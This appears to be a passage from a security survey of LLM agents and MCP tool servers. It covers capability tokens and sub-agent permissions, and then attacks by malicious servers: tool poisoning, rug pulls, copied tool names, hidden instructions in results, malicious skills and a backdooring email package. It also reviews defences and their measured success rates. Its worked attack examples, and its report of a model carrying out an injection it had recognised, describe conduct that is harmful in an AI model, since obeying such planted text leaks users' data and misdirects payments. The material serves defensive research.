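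Narrowable tokens are still uncommon for agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, lists chains of delegation between agents as an open risk because they lack clear ways to narrow permissions from one agent to the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes one system that does use macaroons, CAPMAS, which chooses the initial permissions by how well their meaning matches the task. Zhou and Zhang point out that the cryptography prevents later agents from widening the grant, but a model may have chosen the original permissions.

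### Separate permissions for sub-agents

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) apply attenuation to coding agents. In their main example, a developer asks an agent to fix some failing tests. An orchestrator assigns one sub-agent, the runner, to run the tests and another, the patcher, to edit the code. An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking notice that the signing key has changed, with a new key to put in `src/auth/keys.py`. The new key belongs to the attacker, who could use it to forge logins.

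A list of forbidden files and commands wouldn't catch the edit, because the target is an ordinary source file. A policy for the whole task wouldn't either, since the repair requires permission to edit source files. But the runner, which reads the hostile notice, doesn't need to edit anything.

Their system, CapScope, gives each agent its own permissions:

1. Before any agent reads the contents of the project, a model receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It proposes permissions for the whole task.
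2. Ordinary code in the host checks the proposal and freezes it as a ceiling.
3. When the orchestrator creates a sub-agent, it requests permissions for it, and the host drops any that go beyond the ceiling.
4. Before every tool call, the host checks the permissions of the agent that made the call.

Each permission has an effect (read, write or execute) and a test φ on the arguments. A permission with test φ′ is no broader than one with test φ if both have the same effect and φ′(*a*) ⇒ φ(*a*) for every argument *a*. Permission to write to `src/parser.py` therefore fits within permission to write anywhere in `src/`. The host checks each part of a compound command separately, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't also allow another command joined to it.

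Bouras and colleagues tested four arrangements with Qwen3.5-Flash on five small repair tasks. They hid the attack in five places and ran each combination three times, which gave 75 runs per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
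| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The model was not much harder to fool under CapScope. It proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the host blocked nearly all of them. In 27 of those runs the model tried again after a refusal, which explains part of the extra time. Five runs reached the 900-second limit and raised the mean, while the median was 208 seconds.

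Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the ceiling was too narrow. In two others, the runner found the right edit but the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher. The remaining three fixed the code but ran out of time. The tasks were small Python projects with one bug each. The necessary files are harder to predict in a large job, so narrow ceilings could cause many more failures there.

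CapScope isn't a capability system in Hardy's sense, as Bouras and colleagues say. The model still names files with strings, and the host looks up each name in that agent's table. If the patcher reads a hostile comment in the source code, it is as exposed as Tymshare's compiler was, but only within the files it may edit.

### A token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) divides authority more finely. When the agent proposes a call, a wrapper around the MCP tools requests a token from a policy engine. The engine checks, among other things, that the tool is in its catalogue, that the agent already holds any token the policy requires first, and that the new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination. It then signs a short-lived token for one action on one resource in the current session. A gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call.

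In the example policy for a bank, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must first obtain a token to look up the balance. The agent must also declare a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. The model picks the purpose, so the declaration could be false, but the agent can't reuse the token for a different declared purpose.

An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. The new token covers the same action and resource, and its call budget and lifetime cannot exceed the original's. Each delegation must reduce the number of further delegations allowed, so every chain eventually ends.

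Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of prompt injection:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AGENTCAP | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
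| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

Without an attack, the agents completed 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks with AGENTCAP than without it. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Some of the remaining attacks only tried to make the agent write a false answer, which no check on tool calls can catch. Others used an argument the policy didn't protect or a text source it hadn't marked as untrusted.

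An operator would probably get weaker results. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmarks' own tools and user tasks, but an operator rarely has a complete list of what its staff will ask for. They fixed the policies before running the attacks, but they ran each test only once.

These results depend on more than the tokens. Suppose text in a hostile document causes the agent to try to pay the attacker's account. The action, resource and declared purpose are all permitted, so the policy engine would issue a valid token. AGENTCAP blocks the payment because it also checks whether the recipient appeared in trusted text, which is closer to information-flow tracking. Suresh and Gao state that limiting the scope of capabilities isn't enough when an attacker controls the arguments, but they don't measure how many attacks each mechanism stopped.

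The operator runs the check in both CapScope and AGENTCAP. Neither system helps if an attacker takes over the host and uses the shop's ordinary credentials to reach the payments server by another route. Suresh and Gao assume that no such route exists and leave delegation between separately run agents and tool servers for future work. A tool server could verify AGENTCAP's signatures itself because they use public keys, but it would also need the current call budgets and the list of revoked tokens, which the gateway holds. The payments company checks the refund macaroon itself, so an attacker gains nothing extra by going around the shop's gateway.

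### Tokens in the model's context

Like MCP's state handles, a token in the model's context can leak if a hostile email gets the agent to include it in a reply. Whoever receives the reply can refund order 1182 until the token expires.

The host can keep the real token out of the context and show the model only a label, such as "refund A". When the model asks to use refund A, the host attaches the token to the outgoing call. The label works only inside that host, so it is useless to an attacker who obtains it. The host does the job of the extra bit in memory by separating capabilities from text that the model can copy. CapScope stores its permissions this way, and Zhou and Zhang describe other systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and the agent never sees them.

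Labels don't protect the macaroon from someone who controls the host. The approval service could add a condition that ties the macaroon to the host's network address. An attacker could then still use it from the host, but not from another machine.

Attackers can also plant tokens. Suppose an email contains a link that lets anyone upload files to the sender's storage, and asks the agent to save the customer records there. The link is a valid capability because the attacker has the right to share that storage. Hardy's remedy doesn't stop this attack, since it prevents users from passing on access they don't have. The shop has to prevent the agent from using references that arrive in untrusted text, or track where the customer records may go.

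### Choosing the wrong capability

Suppose the agent has labels for two approved refunds, on orders 1182 and 1190. A hostile email about one order can still cause the model to use the label for the other. The token behind that label is genuine, so the payments server pays the wrong customer.

Capabilities make it possible to write a deputy that doesn't get confused, but they don't guarantee it. Miller and colleagues make this point, comparing a careless program to someone who tries every key on the ring until a door opens. The program has to keep track of what each capability is for. Hardy's compiler could do this easily because its programmers would decide once, in the code, which capability to use for statistics and which for debugging output. A language model has to choose again each time, based on a context that may contain an attacker's text.

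The shop can avoid the problem by having the host open a new conversation for each refund and give the model only that refund's label, so the model can't pick the wrong one. CapScope's runner is safe for the same reason. It never had permission to edit the source code, so the attacker couldn't use the notice to make the runner edit it.

That doesn't work for an agent whose job is to divide a task into subtasks. All three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that the orchestrator normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that hostile text can influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, and so which permissions the sub-agent receives. The ceiling still applies, but an orchestrator misled by an attacker has access to everything below it. In the shop, ordinary code could match each complaint to its approval, but a coding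 task is harder to divide without a model.

### Misuse within the grant

Capability checks don't stop an agent from misusing the authority it has been given. An agent allowed to refund up to $40 can refund the full amount when the customer deserved $10. If it is allowed to write text in a credit note, it can include the customer's new address. CapScope's runner is allowed to run `pytest`, which loads code from the project, so an attacker who can change that code can use a permitted command to execute it. Bouras and colleagues leave these cases to sandboxes and information-flow controls.

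Capabilities do limit the damage. With the refund macaroon and a record of what has been paid, a completely compromised agent costs the shop at most $40 on one order. With the general payments token, the loss could reach the daily cap of $2,000. The shop can calculate both figures without predicting how the attack will work.

Small grants require someone to decide in advance what the agent will need. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the agent receives its authority, because it may discover a necessary file or tool only halfway through. A narrow grant then blocks legitimate work, but widening it leaves room for misuse. CapScope can ask the user to approve a single extra permission, although this feature was turned off in the experiment. Frequent requests would bring back the problem of tired users approving almost everything. Capabilities work well for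 a refund because the order and the amount are settled before the agent starts. An open-ended request such as "sort out this customer's problem" gives the approval service little to write into a token.

The shop can use the same method to limit a tool server. If the invoice server needs to fetch order lines itself, the shop can give it a macaroon that lets it read order 1182 for five minutes, instead of a token for the whole order database. A dishonest developer could keep that order's lines but couldn't fetch any others. The macaroon doesn't restrict what the developer writes in the tool's description or what the server returns to the agent.

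## How a malicious or compromised tool server attacks

A macaroon can limit which order lines the invoice server fetches, but the developer has other ways to do harm. The server supplies text that enters the model's context, receives data from the host, and may run code on the shop's own machines. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most defences for agents guard against hostile data but rely on the tools being trustworthy. CaMeL, for example, controls what goes into a tool call, but not what the tool does with it.

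Suppose from here on that the small developer who runs the invoice server is the attacker.

### Instructions in a tool description

If a tool description contains instructions, the model may follow them even if it never calls that tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack *tool poisoning*.

*Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes tests in which a tool description falsely claimed that the user's operating system needed an extra prefix on every command. The prefix opened the user's home directory to everyone on the machine. The applications and models the company tested, including Claude Desktop, added it to commands they ran with other tools.

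This attack gets past both approval prompts and server isolation. Approval prompts apply to tool calls, but the harmful text is already in the model's context before the first call, and any later prompt is about a tool the user trusts. MCP isolates servers from one another, but the model reads text from all of them and can carry out one server's instructions with another server's tools.

The instructions can also stay inactive until a trigger appears, so a trial run without the trigger would look normal. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the trigger is a common phrase such as "thank you". When the user types it, the model forwards the whole conversation to the attacker.

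In the shop, the developer could describe the customer's full complaint as a required argument of `format_credit_note`. FIDES would block that call, as it blocks a credit note with the customer's new address. But FIDES trusts tool descriptions, so it would allow a $60 refund that a description led the model to request.

### Descriptions that change after approval

An operator who reads every tool description before approving a server may spot a poisoned one. The attacker can avoid this by supplying a harmless description first and replacing it later, so the model receives text the operator hasn't approved. Security researchers call this a *rug pull*.

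Legitimate servers change often enough to hide such a switch. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their general description, software packages or network address. In 40.6% of cases, the server had changed without any new identifier, and 370 servers had moved to a different internet host under the same registry name.

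Most of these changes were presumably ordinary maintenance. The registry doesn't store the descriptions of individual tools, so Kraishan couldn't count changes to the text that a rug pull uses.

### One server's text, another server's tools

In April 2025, Invariant Labs combined a rug pull with an attack on a second server. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent in Cursor, a code editor, with connections to an honest server for WhatsApp messages and a malicious one that offered a fact of the day:

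1. The user approved the fact tool, which had a harmless description.
2. When the malicious server started for the second time, it supplied a new description with instructions about sending WhatsApp messages.
3. When the agent next sent a message, the model replaced the recipient with the attacker's number and added the user's message history.
4. Cursor asked the user to confirm. The prompt showed a phone number and what looked like a short greeting, with the history out of sight to the right.

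The agent never had to call the fact tool. The WhatsApp server received a normal request from its own user's agent and sent the message. A sandbox around the malicious server wouldn't have helped, because the attack only required it to supply text. The attack was a demonstration by researchers and had no victims.

A malicious server can also copy the name of another server's tool. The NSA warns that MCP clients often have no strict way to specify which of two tools with the same name to call. If the invoice server offered its own `refund_order`, the shop's refund requests might go to the developer. The invoice server could then reply "Refunded $40.00" without paying anyone.

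### Instructions in results

The invoice server could also keep its description clean and put instructions in a credit note. Checking the description wouldn't catch this, because the harmful text arrives only after the agent calls the tool.

An honest server can deliver such text without its provider knowing. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs used only the honest WhatsApp server and sent the user a message with hidden instructions. The agent read the message in a list of chats and leaked the user's contacts.

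This was harder than poisoning a description. The researchers had to imitate the format of the server's records, so that the instructions seemed to come after the end of the message. They suggest that models may give less authority to tool results than to tool descriptions, possibly because of their training.

### Code on the user's machine

Malicious code in a server installed locally without a sandbox can do harm without a tool call. If it finds the shop's payments token, it can contact the payments server directly and bypass every check in the host.

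Attackers used this route on a large scale in early 2026 against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Its users install *skills*, packages of instructions and code, from the marketplace ClawHub. Like MCP servers, skills expose the agent to text and code written by strangers.

According to the security company Koi (2026), its researcher Oren Yomtov checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of his own OpenClaw agent and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign. Their professional-looking instructions told users to first install another program, which stole passwords, files and cryptocurrency wallets.

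A few skills hid the attack in working code. Two searched a prediction market as described, but each search also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Another, described as a weather tool, sent the agent's configuration file, including its access keys, to the attacker.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026) counted 1,184 from 12 accounts by 5 February, a higher total because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. Sixty of the packages were still online, with a combined 14,285 downloads. None of these figures measures how many people ran the malware.

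ClawHub then added automatic screening, but Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the marketplace hadn't blocked between February and May. One included a file with 22 MB of filler, which made it too large for many scanners to process.

### Misuse of data the server needs

A server can also do exactly what the host requests and then misuse the data. The call itself is correct, so the host has nothing suspicious to block.

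This happened with postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the company Postmark. Its author published it on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. The first 15 versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email, including any password resets and invoices, to the author's server.

An approval prompt would have shown the correct recipient and text, and the server would have reported success. But the extra recipient appeared in email logs, where a user could have found it.

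Koi noticed the change when its automatic scanner flagged the new version. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, that version came out on 17 September 2025. Nine days later, a public database of malicious software listed the package (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Its author deleted it from npm after Koi made contact, but copies already installed kept working.

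The number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimated about 300 organisations by assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads it reported were in active use. This treats every download as a separate organisation. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,643. If that is right, the rate of 1,500 a week probably did not last long.

Misuse doesn't have to involve stealing data. One skill that Unit 42 found, money-radar, gave financial advice that looked like an ordinary answer but recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The skill fetched the product list from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations after users had installed it.

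### Which refunds would still go through

The payments server's checks can't reveal that the invoice tool's developer influenced the model. Suppose the developer uses a tool description or result to make the agent request refunds. If the refunds fit within the shop's remaining daily cap and the payments company doesn't ask for confirmation by phone, neither safeguard stops them.

| Request | With the shop's general token | With only the $40 macaroon for order 1182 |
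|---|---|---|
| $60 on order 1182 | Accept | Refuse |
| Full refund on an order the developer placed | Accept | Refuse |
| $600 on order 1182 | Refuse | Refuse |
| $60 on another merchant's order | Refuse | Refuse |
| $40 on order 1182, after which the agent sends the complaint to the invoice server | Accept | Accept |

The second request is the most profitable for the developer. If refunds go back to the buyer, inflating a stranger's refund costs the shop money but earns the developer nothing. The developer could instead buy something from the shop, keep it, and get the agent to refund the purchase. The payments server would find a genuine order, a valid token and an amount that the buyer had paid.

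The last refund is correct, so the payments server should accept it. The leak happens in the later call to the invoice server, which the payments server doesn't receive.

### Three kinds of bad server

A server may be malicious from the start, or it may be honest until an attacker takes it over. It may also remain honest and pass on hostile content, as in the second WhatsApp experiment and the attack through GitHub's server. Each leaves different signs at the host:

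| Server | What the host may notice | What may look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious from the start | Instructions in the first description, or a name that imitates a known product | Everything, if the server only misuses data it needs |
| Honest, then taken over | A new description, package version or network address | The name, the publisher and the user's earlier approval |
| Honest, relaying hostile content | Instructions in a result, followed by a call the user didn't request | The description, the code and the server's identity |

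A takeover of a remote server may leave no sign. If the attacker changes only the code on the provider's machine, the host receives the same tool descriptions as before and plausible replies. With a local server, the changed files are at least on the user's machine.

Even after an attack, it can be hard to tell which kind of server was responsible. Koi describes the author of postmark-mcp as a developer with a real reputation who may have turned on his users. Postmark describes the author as an impersonator who built trust before adding the malicious line, and says it had never published an MCP server of its own on npm. A host would have received the same 15 clean versions in either case.

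The difference matters when the shop has to clean up. If someone took over a legitimate invoice server, the shop needs to find out when, because the data it sent before then may be safe. If the developer was malicious from the start, all the data the shop sent may be compromised. If a legitimate mail server relayed a malicious email, disconnecting the server wouldn't remove the email from the mailbox.

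### How often the attacks work

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven agent applications in November 2025. With poisoned tool descriptions, they tried to read private files, record the user's activity, create deceptive links and run a script from the internet. They rated 16 of the 28 combinations of application and attack as safe, 7 as partly safe and 5 as unsafe. Cursor failed all four tests, and the coding agent Cline failed the script test.

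The test gives only limited support for the researchers' conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Cursor used several models under its default setting, while most of the other applications used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and many results were safe because the model refused. Two command-line applications passed the link test only because they couldn't display clickable links. Cursor and Cline ran the script when someone explicitly told them to, which is weaker evidence of poisoning.

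However, Claude Desktop and Claude Code used the same model and got different ratings on two of the four tests, so the application seems to matter.

A larger test from July 2026 separates the two factors better. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 45 attacks on 18 models, each through 12 frameworks (software libraries for building agents). An honest server offered tools for files and web requests, a malicious server supplied the hostile text, and a test file contained a secret. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs, or 22.9%.

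"Succeeded" covers more than completed thefts. In 742 runs, a request reached the attacker's web server, and in 255 of those runs the request contained the secret. Most of the other successes were calls to a dummy tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but forwarded nothing. Some of those calls would probably have done harm in a real attack.

The framework usually made little difference to the attacks' overall success rate, which was between 23.4% and 26.1% for nine of the 12. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it rejects tools with duplicate names, and 14 of the attacks copied a name. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Neither framework checks descriptions for hostile instructions.

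Attacks that put ordinary instructions in descriptions succeeded 27.2% of the time, while those that used invisible characters never succeeded. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a legal or company requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time.

### Do stronger models resist better?

Earlier tests suggested that stronger models were easier to attack. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), the five most capable models followed the poisoned description in over 89% of cases, and GPT-4o did so almost every time. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports a similar pattern from MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases on 45 real servers. One explanation, from *MCP-ITP* (2026), is that stronger models ignored the poisoned text less often. A weak model may be safe only because it can't follow the attacker's instructions.

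The 18 models that Shaikh and Montaruli tested in July 2026, some of them one or two years old by then, don't fit that pattern. The table shows 11 of them:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
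| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor, so greater ability doesn't seem to determine how well a model resists. Shaikh and Montaruli think the developer's safety training is the most likely cause of these differences, but they didn't test this. They also didn't measure how well each model did normal tasks, so a low attack success rate for a small model such as Gemma may partly reflect failed tool calls.

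Recognising an attack doesn't always stop a model from carrying it out. In 4 of the 10 runs where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the tool call the attacker wanted.

The low rates may also understate the risk. All the attacks used or built on published techniques, so newer models may have seen similar ones in training. A real attacker can also adapt to the target. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people wrote their own attacks and hid them in content that agents read. The attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Even 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts is about 60 successful attacks, and a malicious tool server can try again every time a host loads its tool descriptions.

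## Admitting, pinning and confining tool servers

A host can prevent further attacks from a malicious server by refusing to connect to it. But the shop has to decide whether to connect to the invoice server before the developer has done anything visibly wrong, and a server that passes inspection may change later, so an initial inspection isn't enough.

### What a registry checks

Hosts often find tool servers through a *registry*, a public list of each server's name and its package or network address. According to Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, the official MCP registry requires a publisher to prove control of the GitHub account or web domain that the server's name refers to. If a server comes as a container image, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* also requires the image to contain the registered name.

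The registry doesn't check whether the code is safe. Its maintainers leave that to the libraries that store the packages and to marketplaces that build on the registry. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. The invoice developer could register a malicious server under a genuine name.

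Even the name check has failed. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes two flaws from 2026. In the first, when an image library refused a lookup because it had received too many requests, the registry skipped the ownership check and accepted the server. In the second, separate copies of the registry shared a token audience, so an attacker who controlled one copy could use a publisher's token at another and publish under that publisher's name.

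Some marketplaces do more. Docker (2025), which maintains a catalogue of MCP servers, ties each server it builds to one exact version of its source code. Users then know which code to review, although someone still has to review it.

Automatic scans can help vet tool servers. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers in the official registry for known warning signs and found none of the obvious hidden instructions that published tool-poisoning attacks use. That is only mildly reassuring, because a pattern search misses disguised instructions, and a remote server can supply a different description from the one in its published code. Unsafe network settings, such as disabled authentication, appeared in about 6.8% of servers after a correction for false alarms. Popularity was a poor guide, because a project's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with the number of problems in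 it.

### A signed statement and a list of permitted tools

A host can demand more than a registry does. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a check that the host runs before the first tool call. The server publishes a short signed statement at a fixed web address. The statement identifies the server and gives the most sensitive level of data it is cleared to handle, such as "internal" or "confidential". The operator keeps a locked list of trusted signing keys, each with the levels that key may vouch for. The host asks these questions in order and refuses the server at the first "no":

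1. Is the statement readable, and does it describe an MCP server?
2. Does it include a signature and name the signing key?
3. Is that key on the operator's list?
4. Is the key still within its period of validity?
5. May the key vouch for the level in the statement?
6. Does the signature match the statement?
7. Is the level high enough for the planned work?
8. If the statement names particular internet hosts, is the server at one of them?

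The fifth question prevents a server from claiming a higher data level than its key is trusted for. If the shop trusts a key only for "internal" data, a statement that claims "confidential" fails even if its signature is valid.

For each admitted server, the operator also lists the tools that the agent may call, and the host refuses any other call before it sends any data. The shop's list for the invoice server would contain only `format_credit_note`. If the developer added a tool called `refund_order` to that server to intercept refunds, the host would refuse to call it there.

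The host should also hide forbidden tools from the model, because their descriptions can steer it even if it never calls them.

Metere had a language model, Llama 3.2, try to get around both checks. The host refused all 27,025 tool names that weren't on the list and all 14,378 forged statements. These results mostly confirm that the code works as designed, since an exact comparison rejects every altered name and the model had no trusted key to sign with. A smaller set of prepared attacks was more informative because it showed that an earlier version didn't check whether a statement belonged to the internet host that presented it.

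Public servers don't publish such statements yet. Metere's example connects an agent to Google's Gmail server, which has none. The operator signs a local record of the server instead, and most of the protection comes from the list of permitted tools. A common standard may take a while, because the Model Context Protocol security group is still working on requirements for server identity and admission.

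A valid statement proves that the holder of a trusted key vouched for the server, but not that the key holder examined the code. Metere leaves it to other controls to handle misuse of the permitted tools and changes after admission. The design also has no online way to revoke a stolen signing key, so each operator would have to remove the key from its own list.

### Pinning and signing descriptions

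*ChainWatch* (2026) points out that MCP clients have no built-in way to detect a changed tool description. A host can add this check by comparing *hashes*, which are short values computed from a text. In practice, nobody can find a second text with the same hash.

When the shop approves `format_credit_note`, the host stores a hash of the tool's name, description, argument schema and annotations. It recomputes the hash whenever the server sends its tool list, and withholds the tool if the hashes differ. This is called *pinning*. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes MCP-Scan, an existing program that does this. Pinning would have stopped the attack through the fact-of-the-day tool, and it requires nothing from the provider.

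But a hash can't show who wrote the description in the first place. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that providers sign each tool definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool needs. The host checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if it doesn't match. What happens next depends on what the host has stored:

| What the host receives | What it does |
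|---|---|
| A tool it has never seen | Asks the user to approve it |
| A newer version than the approved one | Asks again |
| The approved version number with different content | Reports possible tampering and asks again |
| An older version | Follows the operator's policy, which may be to allow, warn or block |
| The approved version, unchanged | Uses the tool |

The signature stops an attacker who imitates the payments company's `refund_order` or alters its description on the way to the host. It shows who wrote a description but not whether the description is harmless. The invoice developer can sign a poisoned description with a genuine key, and an attacker who takes over the developer's account may get that key too. The poisoned description then reaches the user as an approval request, and whether it is caught depends on how carefully the user reads it.

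A definition also reveals little about the code behind it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider later changes the program on the server so that it searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds. If the provider doesn't change the definition, the definition's hash and signature stay valid. ETDI can also include a hash of the service's formal interface description, which exposes some changes behind the tool. But an attacker can add code that steals data without changing the interface, and *MCP-38* (2026) lists such back doors as a form of rug pull. Bhatt and colleagues published a demonstration of ETDI but no measurements.

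*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) comes closer to pinning the code. An agent's certificate contains one hash over all its tools, and any change blocks access until a person or organisation approves the new set. The hash covers the source code of open-source tools, but only the name, version and interface of closed-source ones. If the invoice developer keeps the code private, Zhou's hash has the same gap as ETDI.

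### When to ask for approval again

If the host asked about every change, people would soon approve the requests without reading them. Among the registry servers that had changed at all, Kraishan found that at least half had first done so on the day they appeared. The operator can reduce the number of requests by treating changes according to the harm they could do:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
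| A tool disappears | No approval needed |
| A new tool appears | Leave it off the permitted list until the agent needs it |
| An approved tool's description, arguments or annotations change | Hold the tool back and show a reviewer the difference |
| The provider publishes a new package | Keep running the old one until someone has reviewed the new one |
| The server moves to another internet host or uses a new signing key | Stop sending data until the provider confirms the change by another route |

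Kraishan recommends pinning packages by their hash and asking for consent again when a server moves to another internet host. The other responses in the table are based on the same reasoning.

Pinning the package would have protected postmark-mcp users, who could have stayed on the last clean version while a reviewer compared it with the next. But an old version keeps its security flaws, so the review can't wait long.

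*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry descriptions for 89 days and found that rechecking only the servers that have changed before, which might save an operator time, misses changes on other servers. The study recommends tying each approval to the exact text and also checking all servers at regular intervals. It didn't observe the live tools, so its results don't show how often a host should recheck those.

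### Checking what a remote machine runs

The shop can pin a package that runs on its own machine, but it can't see the code on a remote server. *Remote attestation* provides some evidence of what that code is. For example, a security chip in the remote machine can record and sign hashes of the software that starts there. Someone who knows the expected hashes can then tell whether the expected software is running.

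Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, use this kind of evidence to decide on individual tool calls. Low-risk calls can go ahead with an ordinary access token. If `format_credit_note` needed more protection, a call would go through these steps:

1. The host sets the limits of the call, which are this tool, order 1182 and no onward transfer to other services.
2. The invoice server's machine supplies signed evidence of the software it is running. The evidence includes a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old copy as new.
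3. A *verifier* compares the evidence with the provider's policy on acceptable software. It signs the result and gives it an expiry time.
4. A *lease issuer* checks the access token, the verifier's result and the limits of the call. It then issues a *lease*, a short-lived grant for this call, from this host, to this software.
5. The host sends the call with the token, the lease and proof that it holds the key named in the lease.
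6. A *gate* on the provider's side checks all of these, including the age of the evidence. If everything matches, the gate lets the tool run and marks a single-use lease as spent.

The refund macaroon also limits one operation, but it doesn't specify which software may carry it out. The lease adds that condition, and the gate checks it just before the tool runs.

The timing matters because an attacker can swap the software after the machine has supplied its evidence. Ding and colleagues simulated such swaps with different limits on the age of the verifier's result. A limit of 50 milliseconds blocked all the swaps, 500 milliseconds blocked 60%, and 5,000 milliseconds blocked none. A check made when the host first connects therefore gives little protection later, although the exact figures depend on the delays in the simulation.

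The design assumes that an attacker may control the tool's application, its configuration or an onward proxy, but not the host, the verifier, the lease issuer or the gate. The gate must also be the only way to reach the tool. These assumptions are plausible for a large payments company where one team runs the gate and an attacker has broken into another team's refund application. They are much less plausible for the invoice server, because if one developer runs the whole service, whoever takes it over probably controls the gate too.

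Ding and colleagues compared ACLE-MCP with four weaker arrangements. They ran four kinds of normal task and six kinds of misuse ten times each. The misuse included calling the wrong tool and reusing a grant for another step. Every arrangement completed all the normal tasks.

| Arrangement | Kinds of misuse blocked | Time within which 95% of normal calls finished |
|---|---|---|
| Access token only | 0 of 6 | 12.2 ms |
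| Token, with attestation at connection | 0 of 6 | 17.3 ms |
| Rules on the order and arguments of calls | 5 of 6 | 11.1 ms |
| Narrow grant without attestation | 4 of 6 | 11.6 ms |
| ACLE-MCP | 6 of 6 | 15.3 ms |

This comparison is little help in judging attestation, because ordinary rules blocked five of the six kinds of misuse without any evidence about the machine. In another of their experiments, which is more relevant, the complete system blocked all 190 attacks. When the researchers removed attestation and the check on which software was running, 30 attacks got through, all involving compromised, substituted or mismatched software. When they removed only the freshness check, 20 got through.

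ACLE-MCP added 3.1 milliseconds (25.7%) to the access-token time in the table. The overhead would probably be larger in a real deployment, because the main tests ran locally with simulated attestation and stored results. Ding and colleagues also verified signed evidence from a virtual security chip, but didn't measure the overhead of doing so in production.

Attestation shows which code is running but not whether that code is malicious. In ACLE-MCP, the provider's policy determines which software is acceptable, so a malicious invoice developer could approve the malicious program. To rule this out, someone independent would have to read the source code, confirm that the developer built the approved program from it, and control the policy. Even then, the program could pass data to another service that the provider hasn't declared. Ding and colleagues exclude this case unless the data takes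 a monitored route.

### Confining a local server

If the developer supplies the program, the shop can run the invoice server on its own machine and restrict what the server can access. Model Context Protocol guidance requires a host that offers one-click installation to show the complete command that starts the server, warn the user that it runs code on their machine, and ask for approval. This helps only users who can interpret the command, whereas a sandbox restricts the server even if they can't.

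*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) combines a sandbox with permissions like those of Android apps. Each server comes with a list of the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user narrows each permission to something specific, such as one folder or one web address. The server runs in a container that starts with no access and is given only what both the list and the user allow.

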